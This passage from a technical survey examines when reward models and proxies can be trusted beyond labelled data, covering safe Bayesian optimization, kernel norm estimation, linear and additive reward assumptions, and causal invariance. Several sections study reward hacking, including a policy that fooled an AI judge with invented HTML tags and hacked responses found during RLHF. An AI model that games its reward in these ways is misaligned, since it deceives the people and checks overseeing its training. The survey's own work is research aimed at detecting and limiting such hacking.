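For order 1, the factor is 2.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It has the same effect as replacing $M$ with $M/\varepsilon$. It applies even if the true function is much more self-similar than the statistician assumed, so the statistician cannot use the data to choose $\varepsilon$ either. Assuming self-similarity therefore replaces a guess of $M$ with a guess of $\varepsilon$, though $\varepsilon$ is a ratio and doesn't depend on the units of the target. Bull suggests setting such constants from knowledge of the field or by convention, as with the 95% confidence level.

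### Optimizers that search for the right smoothness

An optimizer that can keep measuring the target is in a better position, since it can try a smoothness assumption and see how well it works. But not knowing the smoothness still hurts its performance. Liu and Singh (2023) prove in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* that no algorithm can achieve the best possible cumulative regret for two kernels of different regularity at once.

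Suppose the inputs have one coordinate and an algorithm achieves the optimal rate for the Matérn kernel with $\nu = \tilde\nu$. If the true function is rougher, with $\nu < \tilde\nu$, then apart from logarithmic factors its worst-case regret must grow at least as fast as

$$T^{\frac{1+2\tilde\nu+\tilde\nu\nu}{(1+2\tilde\nu)(1+\nu)}}.$$

With $\tilde\nu = 2.5$ and $\nu = 0.5$, this is $T^{0.81}$, while an algorithm designed for $\nu = 0.5$ achieves $T^{0.75}$. Over a million rounds, the two differ by a factor of about 2.2, ignoring constants. Liu and Singh show that an existing method, CORRAL, matches this limit by running several algorithms with different assumptions and learning which to favour. Its average regret per round still tends to zero, so the result is much less discouraging than Low's theorem.

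Ziomek and colleagues use a similar idea for an unknown length scale. The earlier algorithm by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause keeps shortening the length scale, so that the set of functions it considers must eventually include the true one. But it never returns to longer length scales, so it goes on exploring more than necessary. The new algorithm, LB-GP-UCB, gradually adds shorter length scales while keeping the longer ones. It works as follows:

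1. For each candidate length scale, calculate a bound on the regret that the Gaussian-process optimizer GP-UCB would have if that length scale were suitable.
2. Let the candidate with the smallest bound choose the next input, and measure the function there.
3. Discard any candidate whose results are worse than the others' by more than its bound allows.

The older algorithm's regret bound is $g(T)$ times the bound for an optimizer that knows the best length scale. The new algorithm reduces this factor to about $\log g(T)$, so a factor of 100 becomes about 4.6. Ziomek and colleagues also extend the method to an unknown norm bound.

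The user still has to decide how quickly the algorithm introduces shorter length scales, and never gets confirmation that it has reached a suitable one. Only the measurements in step 2 can expose an unsuitable length scale, and training against a frozen reward model has no such measurements.

### What a wrong norm bound does

These algorithms can afford to make mistakes while they search. In robotics or medicine, one bad trial may destroy a machine or harm a patient. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is meant for such cases. It looks for the maximum of an unknown function while avoiding, with high probability, every input whose value is below a threshold $h$. It starts from inputs known to be safe and adds a new input $x'$ only if some safe input $x$ satisfies

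$$\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)-L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The guarantee requires a valid $\beta$, which depends on the norm bound $B$. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that every implementation they knew of replaced $\beta$ with a convenient value, such as 2, 3 or 4.

They tested the consequences on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10 under the squared exponential kernel. The threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below each function's mean, so every function had safe and unsafe regions. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements per run. The SafeOpt variants, except the one with $\beta = 2$, computed a valid $\beta$ from the stated $B$, allowing a 1% failure probability. LoSBO, their own alternative in the last row, does not use a norm bound for safety.

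| Algorithm | Runs that could not start | Runs with a safety violation | Violations for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

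Final performance measures how far the best input found rises from the threshold (0%) towards the true maximum (100%).

With $B = 2.5$, a quarter of the true value, more than 13% of runs were unsafe for the worst function, even though the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. The average violation rate was still below the permitted 1%, so someone who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

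Choosing a large $B$ as a precaution also works poorly. Doubling the correct value prevented more than two thirds of the runs from starting, because the band was so wide that the algorithm could not certify any new input as safe. Even the correct value prevented 30% of the runs from starting. A user would have to know the norm to within a small factor to choose $B$ well.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the kernel norm and found none that would help a user put an upper bound on it. Some define the norm through values at finitely many points, which in practice give only lower bounds. Others describe it as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, which helps intuition but doesn't show how to turn practical knowledge into a number. They know of no way to derive a concrete bound from realistic assumptions, except in trivial cases.

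The kernel also has to be right. Fiedler and colleagues found safety violations when the assumed length scale was four times too long, even though the algorithm used the true norm. The frequency of these violations is unclear because the paper reports them in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function, and the overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function.

### Safety from a slope limit alone

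LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, changes one step of SafeOpt. It no longer uses the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. Suppose the noise in each measurement is at most $E$ and the target's slope is at most $L$. After measuring $y_t$ at $x_t$, the algorithm adds every input $x$ for which

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h.$$

Every such input is safe, because the true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$ and the slope limit bounds how far it can fall from there. For example, with $y_t = 0.8$, $E = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, every input within 0.25 of $x_t$ is safe. Their safety is certain if the two limits are correct, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe input to measure next, but a bad model can now only slow the search. Users can therefore tune $\beta$ for performance, and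 with $\beta = 2$, LoSBO did better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. No proof shows that LoSBO will explore enough to find the best safe input, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to on some functions.

The comparison gave LoSBO information that a user would not have. Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ by finding the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%. SafeOpt received the same slope limit and, in one version, the true norm. This made the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that anyone could obtain $L$ in practice. They defend the Lipschitz assumption by arguing that engineers often know how sensitive a system is to its settings. They reject estimating $L$ during the run because the necessary measurements would also have to be safe.

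This advantage mostly disappears for text. In the polar bear example, where $L$ was at least 16.7, LoSBO's rule with exact labels and a threshold of 0.5 would certify only sentences within 0.03 of the accurate one. The rule would therefore exclude the harmless paraphrase as well as the negation.

### Estimating the kernel norm

Other researchers have kept the norm bound and tried to estimate it. Labels alone give only a lower bound on the norm, so each method needs an extra assumption to get an upper one.

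*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise. Each is a sum of kernel bumps, with some coefficients fixed by the data and the rest drawn at random from a range the user chooses. The norm estimate has to be at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. As measurements accumulate, they constrain the random functions more tightly and the estimate falls. For a function with norm 1, the method accepted estimates above 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

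The guarantee assumes that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the target's norm. According to the paper, this assumption can fail, especially if the target has a very large norm, there are few measurements, and the user has chosen too narrow a range for the coefficients. One example is a target that looks smooth but has a hidden peak.

The later paper *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with a value near the top of the list of random norms. The target's norm is unlikely to exceed this value if, as the method assumes, it and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The method underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 test functions, well within the permitted 10%. However, the test functions were also sums of randomly placed kernel bumps, so the result is weak evidence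 about other kinds of target. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum for 30 trials without a failure.

Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption amounts to being able to sample from the same source that produced the target, which nobody can do in practice. Generating random functions imposes a prior on the target, so their guarantee is essentially Bayesian. For a reward model, this prior would be a belief about how complicated human judgement is, and the estimate was supposed to replace that belief.

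Wenzel and colleagues avoid random functions. They compute the interpolant's norm on denser and denser grids and extrapolate to the limit. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest measured point. If the target is somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's function space requires, the missing part of the squared norm shrinks at least as fast as a power of $\eta$. Their first algorithm therefore fits the curve

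$$\|g_\eta\|_k^2 \approx c - c'\eta^{b}$$

to the norms of successive interpolants $g_\eta$, and $\sqrt c$ is the estimate. Their second algorithm measures how much the interpolant changes from one grid to the next and adds up all future changes as a geometric series, to get an upper bound.

The estimates are very accurate. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ under one Matérn kernel, the true norm is 4.49880 and the two algorithms gave 4.49859 and 4.49873. The second algorithm is supposed to give an upper bound, but its estimate here is slightly too low, although Wenzel and colleagues write that the bound always held in their tests. In the other 15 cases with a known finite norm, the second estimate was at least as large as the true value to the precision they report. The method can also detect a function that lies outside the kernel's space, because the interpolants' norms then grow without limit.

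No finite grid can rule out a narrow peak between its points, so the extrapolation doesn't remove the asymmetry. The theory describes the limit of ever denser grids, and Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to finitely many points is partly heuristic. They used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and $81^2 = 6{,}561$ for functions of two. A grid with 81 points per coordinate would require about $10^{19}$ measurements for a function of ten variables.

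### Human comparisons as data

The method of Wenzel and colleagues needs exact values of the target at points that fill the domain. The labels for a reward model are inexact, and the labeled points do not fill the domain.

Noise in human comparisons can make the target look rougher than it is, so the observed roughness isn't even a reliable lower bound on the target's roughness unless the developer first allows for the noise. Suppose 100 people compare two equally good responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated difference in value has a standard error of 0.2, and reducing it to 0.001 would take four million comparisons. Interpolation magnifies such errors when the responses are similar. If their similarity is 0.999 and their estimated values are 0 and 0.2, the interpolant has a norm of 4.5, even though a target that is zero on both could have a norm of zero. If the responses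 are 0.01 apart, the same error looks like a slope of 20.

Labelling more of the starting policy's own responses would reduce the noise, but it would only make the labels denser in one region of the domain. The distance from an off-distribution response to the nearest label may hardly change. At best, the extrapolation would estimate the norm of the target restricted to the labelled region. The norm over all responses is at least as large and could be much larger.

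In robotics, there is reason to expect the target to be smoother in some regions than in others. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the state slowly settles down, and with 1.0001 it moves away exponentially, so a reward for staying near the resting point changes abruptly between the two. They expect the target to be roughest in the unsafe regions that their algorithm avoids, so they estimate separate norms for small neighbourhoods of the measured points. Local estimates suit an algorithm that moves outward in small steps and measures the result of each one.

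A policy trained against a frozen reward model gets no such measurements. If a developer estimates roughness from existing labels and applies that estimate to the policy's new responses, they are assuming that human judgement is no rougher on those responses than on the labelled ones. Pfister and Bühlmann make a similar assumption about derivatives.

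## Assuming the target has a simple form

If we assume only that the target is smooth, we can infer little about distant responses from a label. Assuming the target has a simple form can let us infer much more, because a few numbers may then determine its value everywhere. If the target is a straight line, two exact labels at different points determine its value a thousand units away.

### Adding up separate contributions

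Suppose two yes-or-no features describe an explanation: whether it includes a worked example ($x_1$) and whether it stays under 100 words ($x_2$). Raters value an explanation with neither feature at 0.2, one with only the example at 0.6, and one that is only short at 0.5. The target is additive if it has the form $f(x_1,x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$. The example then always adds 0.4 and brevity always adds 0.3, so

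$$f(1,1) = 0.6 + 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.9,$$

although nobody has rated a short explanation with an example.

The guarantee no longer holds if the target may also include an interaction, $c\,x_1x_2$. This term is zero for all three labelled explanations, so the labels are compatible with every value of $c$. If squeezing an example into 100 words makes it unintelligible, $c$ might be −0.8 and the true value 0.1.

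Additivity is refutable, since raters can judge the missing combination. Pairwise comparisons between responses to the same prompt are sufficient, because any prompt-only term cancels in

$$c = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

A developer can estimate $c$ from two of the differences, $f(1,1)-f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)-f(0,0)$. With 100 comparisons for each, the standard error of $c$ is at least 0.28, so an interaction much smaller than 0.55 could go unnoticed.

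### Splitting the target into groups of variables

Few targets are fully additive, but some may have interactions only within small groups of variables. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) studies what this structure allows in offline optimization, where an engineer has a fixed set of measured designs, such as proteins with known fluorescence, and wants a better design without taking new measurements. A developer with a frozen reward model is in a similar position.

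Two variables are functionally independent if $f$ is the sum of one function that ignores the first variable and another that ignores the second. For a smooth function, this means that

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = 0$$

everywhere. Connecting every pair of variables that is not independent gives a graph. Kuba and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, $f$ is a sum of functions $f_C(x_C)$, one for each group $C$ of mutually connected variables that no further variable could join. If seven variables form three overlapping triangles, for example,

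$$f(x) = f_1(x_0,x_1,x_2) + f_2(x_2,x_3,x_4) + f_3(x_4,x_5,x_6).$$

The best design can then be absent from the data, as long as the best setting of each group appears somewhere. Standard regret bounds contain a coverage factor, the largest ratio between a design's probability under some policy and its probability in the data. With uniform data and ten variables that take five values each, this factor is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. For groups of two variables, it is 25. Without an assumption about form, a cautious optimizer that treats every unmeasured design as unreliable can only return the best measured one.

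With $m$ groups and $n$ labels, the theorem bounds regret, up to a constant and with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\sigma}}\;\cdot\;\max_{C,\,\pi,\,x_C}\frac{\pi(x_C)}{p(x_C)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac{m\sum_C \log(|\mathcal F_C|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\pi(x_C)$ and $p(x_C)$ are the probabilities of a group's setting under a policy and in the data, and $\mathcal F_C$ is the set of candidate functions for the group. The set must include the true function, and every candidate must be bounded and average zero over the data. The number $\sigma$ limits the correlation in the data between functions of different groups. In the example with explanations, if the three labelled kinds are equally common, the ordinary coverage factor is infinite, but the factor for single features is 3, and $\sigma = 1/2$ adds a factor of only 1.4.

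If $\sigma = 1$, the bound is infinite. This happens if every short explanation has an example and every long one lacks it, because the effect of length cannot then be separated from the effect of the example. Kuba and colleagues limit the correlation only between pairs of groups, which is not enough when there are three or more groups. Suppose every labelled response has exactly one of three features. Each pair of features then has a correlation of only −1/2, but adding one point to the value of each feature and subtracting one point from the baseline leaves every labelled value unchanged. The labels therefore do not determine the value of a response with all three features.

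In experiments where the groups were known, regret stayed near zero as the number of variables grew, while choosing the best design in the data did worse and worse. In harder tests, 11 to 41 variables were grouped in overlapping triangles and disguised by a random transformation, and the method had to find the groups itself. It produced better designs than the alternatives, including a standard conservative method, and its advantage grew with the number of variables. The true functions in these tests were built as sums over small groups, so the results are not evidence that human judgement has this form.

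### Interactions that appear only under optimization

Kuba and colleagues find the groups using the fact that, for inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of $x_i x_j f(x)$ equals the average of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. If the average of $x_i x_j f(x)$ over the data is close to zero, their method treats $x_i$ and $x_j$ as independent.

The derivative can average zero without being zero everywhere. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_3$, which averages zero, so the method would miss this three-way interaction. It would also miss an interaction that begins only when two variables both exceed 4, which happens in about one Gaussian sample in a billion.

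Optimization can make such rare combinations common. Suppose two features each occur in 1% of the starting policy's responses, independently of each other, and the reward model gives one point for each. Both occur together in one response in 10,000. Optimization with strength $\beta = 5$ multiplies the odds of each feature by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises its frequency to 60%. If the two features interact harmfully, the harm might show up once in a large validation set but would affect 36% of the optimized policy's responses.

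A developer who suspects a particular interaction can write responses that combine the features and have people compare them. Checking every interaction is harder, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A policy can also exploit features that nobody listed, such as the invented HTML tags that fooled Ackermann and colleagues' AI judge.

### Rewards that are linear in learned features

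Many reward models use a language model to turn a prompt and response $z$ into a feature vector $h(z)$, then calculate the score as a weighted sum, $\hat\theta\cdot h(z)$. Theoretical work on RLHF commonly assumes that the target has the same form, $R^*(z) = \theta^*\cdot h(z)$, with different weights. The labels then only have to determine the weights. Interpretability research offers another way to choose the features.

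Let $u_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let

$$A = \sum_i u_i u_i^\top .$$

If the differences average zero, $A$ is their covariance matrix multiplied by the number of comparisons. Standard results give a number $b$ such that, with high probability, $(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta^*-\hat\theta) \le b^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted difference between two responses whose features differ by $v$ is at most

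$$b\,\sqrt{v^\top A^{-1} v}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, $b^2 = 10$, and three features that vary independently. The first differs by 1 in every comparison, so its entry in $A$ is 1,000 and the error is at most 0.1 per unit. The second differs by only 0.1, so its entry is 10 and the error can be 1 per unit. The third never differs, so its entry is zero, $A$ has no inverse, and the error has no limit. A policy that changed the third feature could gain or lose any amount. An upper limit on the length of $\theta^*$ would make the error finite, but this is again a kernel-norm bound, which cannot be inferred from the comparisons.

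Even for the first feature, a response 50 units away can have an error of 5, and this figure assumes the relationship stays linear that far. It might not stay linear if, for example, extra detail improves an answer for the first hundred words but spoils it after a thousand.

Whether comparisons can refute linearity depends on the number of features. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so 1,000 comparisons can have linearly independent feature differences. If they do, some set of weights fits any 1,000 reward differences exactly. With 128 features, 1,000 exact reward differences could refute linearity. But the assumption is also stronger with fewer features, because two responses with the same features must have the same value. If the features do not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, no choice of weights can give the real one a higher value.

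### Penalizing unfamiliar features

The theory behind two recent methods against reward hacking relies on linearity. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model generates $N$ responses and the reward model selects one. Its method, caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Large prediction errors suggest that a response is unusual, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the response's score.

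Their analysis assumes that the target and proxy are both linear and agree on a subspace $V$ of the features. The target depends only on features in $V$, while the proxy also responds to others. Suppose that responses have Gaussian features, and that those inside $V$ are uncorrelated with those outside it. Let $a$ be the standard deviation of the target and $e$ that of the proxy's error. Ordinary best-of-$N$ selection then loses a fixed share of the improvement that perfect selection would achieve,

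$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^2/a^2}},$$

which is 29% if $e = a$ and 68% if $e = 3a$. With a suitable penalty, the loss stays below a limit that does not depend on $N$. The best available value grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the share lost tends to zero.

The advantage can require a very large $N$. With 100 independent directions outside $V$, unit variances and $a = e = 1$, the bound guarantees an improvement only for $N$ above $10^{150}$. The real loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem is of little use for practical values of $N$.

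Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions with known answers. They trained the second network only on responses to the school math problems in GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, then the accuracy at $N = 512$.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
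| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty clearly helped, but the linear theory does not explain these results well. In the theory, the reward model's choices keep improving as $N$ grows, though more slowly than they should. In the experiments, accuracy fell. The penalty also carries no information about quality in the theory, yet selecting by the penalty alone beat the reward model on all three test sets. One likely reason is that the penalty favours responses that give the final answer in the required format, as in the examples Yu and colleagues discuss.

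The theorem also covers another version of the method, in which the second network predicts the output of a randomly initialized network. On GSM8K, this version reached at most 74.9% at $N = 512$, compared with 81.0% for the version that predicts the reward model's features.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar penalty during reinforcement learning. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 features, with a training objective that keeps information about human preferences and discards the rest. The policy then pays a penalty proportional to

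$$\sqrt{(h(z)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h(z)-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the starting policy's responses. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the feature rarely varies that much.

The penalty has almost the same formula as the error width for linear rewards. Miao and colleagues derive it by taking the lowest reward that any plausible weights would give and assuming that the labelled responses come from the starting policy. In their experiments, however, InfoRM calculates the score from its features with a multilayer network instead of a weighted sum. And the labelled responses came from existing Anthropic data sets, whereas the starting policies were trained on ShareGPT, a different collection of conversations.

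Llama2-7B policies trained with InfoRM won 58.5% and lost 13.9% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts against policies trained with a standard reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. On harmlessness prompts they won 63.6% and lost 7.6%. InfoRM with the distance penalty won 28.2% and lost 24.2% against InfoRM alone on helpfulness, and won 39.2% and lost 16.3% on harmlessness, so the penalty helped mainly with harmlessness. InfoRM also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark outside its training distribution, from 64.9% to 68.7%, while accuracy on held-out pairs from the training distribution barely changed.

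Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked were far from the others in InfoRM's feature space. In a standard reward model, unusual features did not reliably indicate hacking. The penalty therefore works only with features that separate hacked responses from the rest, and it does not catch a bad response whose features look ordinary.

### Testing new responses before trusting a classifier

The error width uses only the labelled data and the response in question. A developer can also collect a large sample of the new policy's responses without labelling them, and check whether a guarantee extends to them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, formalize this idea for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a response is acceptable. A learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled examples from a new one, and either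 rejects or returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

- If it returns a classifier, the classifier is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new distribution.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it does not reject.

The guarantee holds for any new distribution. It covers errors on the new policy's own responses, so it avoids the problem that Fluri and colleagues identified with average error on the labelled distribution.

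The guarantee requires the true judgement to belong to a known class of functions. One example is a halfspace, which outputs yes when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold, like a linear reward with a pass mark. Suppose there are two features, the threshold is zero, and the labels determine the direction of the boundary to within 1 degree. Then only inputs within 1 degree of the estimated boundary have uncertain labels. They make up 1.1% of a Gaussian training distribution. If they make up 40% of the new inputs, the learner rejects. The label of an input very far from the training data can still be certain, provided the input is not near the boundary.

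A more general method compares moments, which are averages of products of features:

1. Estimate all moments up to degree $k$ on the new inputs, and reject if any differs much from its value in training.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled data and use its sign as the classifier.

This works if the true function lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close on average over the training inputs. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. If enough moments match between the training inputs and the new inputs, the two polynomials are also close on average over the new inputs, and the true function still lies between them.

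*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to numerical values, which are closer to what a reward model predicts. The table lists some cases with known algorithms, where $d$ is the number of features. Labels are imperfect if no function in the class fits them exactly.

| Function class | Training distribution | Labels | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
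| Halfspaces with threshold zero | Log-concave, equal spread in all directions | Imperfect | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ | Klivans and colleagues |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Exact | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ | Klivans and colleagues |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Imperfect | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ | Klivans and colleagues |
| Intersections of $\ell$ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Imperfect | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ | Klivans and colleagues |
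| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform on $\{\pm1\}^d$ | Imperfect | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ | Klivans and colleagues |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, without heavy tails | Numerical | Polynomial | *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* |

Imperfect labels can greatly increase the computation needed for learning. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the third row gives $10^{200}$ steps and the second about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For some classes, such as convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in $d$.

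The assumption about the training distribution is also hard to drop. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without it, even halfspaces probably can't be learned in polynomial time. This becomes possible if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice, as a developer with human raters can.

Optimization is meant to change a policy's responses, so a learner that is only required to accept an unchanged distribution might reject every time. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives learners for intersections of halfspaces and some convex sets. These learners must accept a wide class of new distributions, including some far from the training distribution. Other learners abstain on individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole sample, which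 would let a developer send only those responses to raters. In either case, further optimization changes the distribution again, so the developer has to repeat the test.

No test on unlabelled responses can check how people would judge them. With imperfect labels, the guarantee depends on

$$\lambda = \min_{f}\big(\text{error of } f \text{ in training} + \text{error of } f \text{ on the new distribution}\big),$$

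where the minimum is over the function class. Klivans and colleagues achieve an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues come close to $\lambda$ itself. Klivans and colleagues also prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. If people judge the labelled responses by one halfspace and the new ones by another, $\lambda$ may be large, but the unlabelled responses look exactly the same as if it were zero.

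A developer can refute the assumption that $\lambda$ is small only with labels on the new responses. With enough of these labels, the developer could measure the classifier's error on those responses directly.

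## Relationships that stay the same across environments

Causal invariance is the assumption that people judge new responses by the same rule as the labelled ones, provided the rule is stated in terms of the features that cause their judgments. For example, if accuracy makes an answer valuable, the relationship between accuracy and value should stay the same whether a person or an optimized policy wrote the answer. But if length merely accompanied accuracy in the labelled answers, the relationship between length and value can change when a policy starts adding words.

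### Causes, effects and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which calculates it from its direct causes and a random term of its own. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use this example, where $N(0,v)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance $v$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,v), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,v), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

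Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. Setting $X_1$ to 5 gives $Y$ an average of 5, while setting $X_2$ to 5 does not change $Y$. Each environment, meaning a setting in which someone collects data, has its own version of the equations.

Suppose an analyst predicts $Y$ by linear regression, and environments differ in $v$. The coefficient of $Y$ on $X_1$ is always 1. The variance of $Y$ is $2v$ and that of $X_2$ is $2v+1$, so the coefficient on $X_2$ is

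$$\frac{2v}{2v+1},$$

which is 0.67 at $v=1$ and 0.95 at $v=10$. It changes because $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$, and the noise matters less when $Y$ varies more.

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the data, which produces a model that relies heavily on the copy, $X_2$. With equal amounts of data from $v=10$ and $v=20$, the model gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.94 and $X_1$ a weight of 0.06. If someone then sets $X_2$ to a million, the model's prediction for $Y$ rises to about 940,000, although $Y$ itself and any prediction made from $X_1$ alone stay the same.

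The relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, because those changes don't alter the equation that determines the outcome. But the list of causes has to be complete. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that if a hidden variable influences both a predictor $X$ and the outcome $Y$, an intervention on $X$ can change the distribution of $Y$ given $X$.

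Using only the causes can make predictions less accurate. At $v=10$, the prediction from $X_1$ has an error variance of 10, compared with 0.91 for the best prediction from both variables. Christiansen and colleagues recall that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily strong, but another predictor may do better when they are mild. Interventions are unlikely to be mild when a policy is optimized against a proxy, since the policy is rewarded for any change that raises its score.

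### A predictor of survival that failed

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known medical example of acting on a predictor. Among people who have survived a heart attack, frequent premature heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, and CAST tested whether they also save lives. In the trial, 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and the 1,727 whose premature beats a drug suppressed were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

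The researchers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to the final counts in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%) after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the trial's second phase also ended early, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on a third drug, moricizine.

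The death counts do not show why the treatment failed. Premature beats may be a symptom of heart damage that kills in some other way, or the drugs may have caused deaths that outweighed any benefit from suppressing the beats. In either case, fewer premature beats no longer predicted better survival once a drug caused the reduction.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that earlier pharmaceutical data on these two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the danger. The trial's own result may not hold across patient groups either. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended it from patients with a recent heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

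### Searching for the invariant causes

CAST could identify the effect of the drugs because it assigned them at random. Invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, looks for causes in data from several environments without requiring anyone to know what changed between them. Its premise is that for some set $S^*$ of the candidate variables, every environment $e$ satisfies

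$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k\in S^*}\gamma^*_k X^e_k + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the coefficients and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the variables in $S^*$. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of $Y$ are such a set, as long as no environment intervenes on $Y$ itself.

The method has three steps:

1. For every subset $S$ of the candidate variables, test whether one regression of $Y$ on $S$ fits all the environments. One version fits a regression to the pooled data and checks that the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
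2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at significance level $\alpha$. The estimate $\hat S$ contains the variables that all the kept subsets share.
3. For each kept subset, calculate a confidence region for its coefficients at level $1-\alpha$. The union of these regions is $\hat\Gamma$.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P(\gamma^*\in\hat\Gamma)\ge 1-2\alpha.$$

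With $\alpha=0.05$, the method selects a false cause at most 5% of the time, and its region contains the true coefficients at least 90% of the time. The first guarantee holds because the method tests $S^*$ and keeps it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When $S^*$ is kept, any variable shared by all the kept sets must belong to it.

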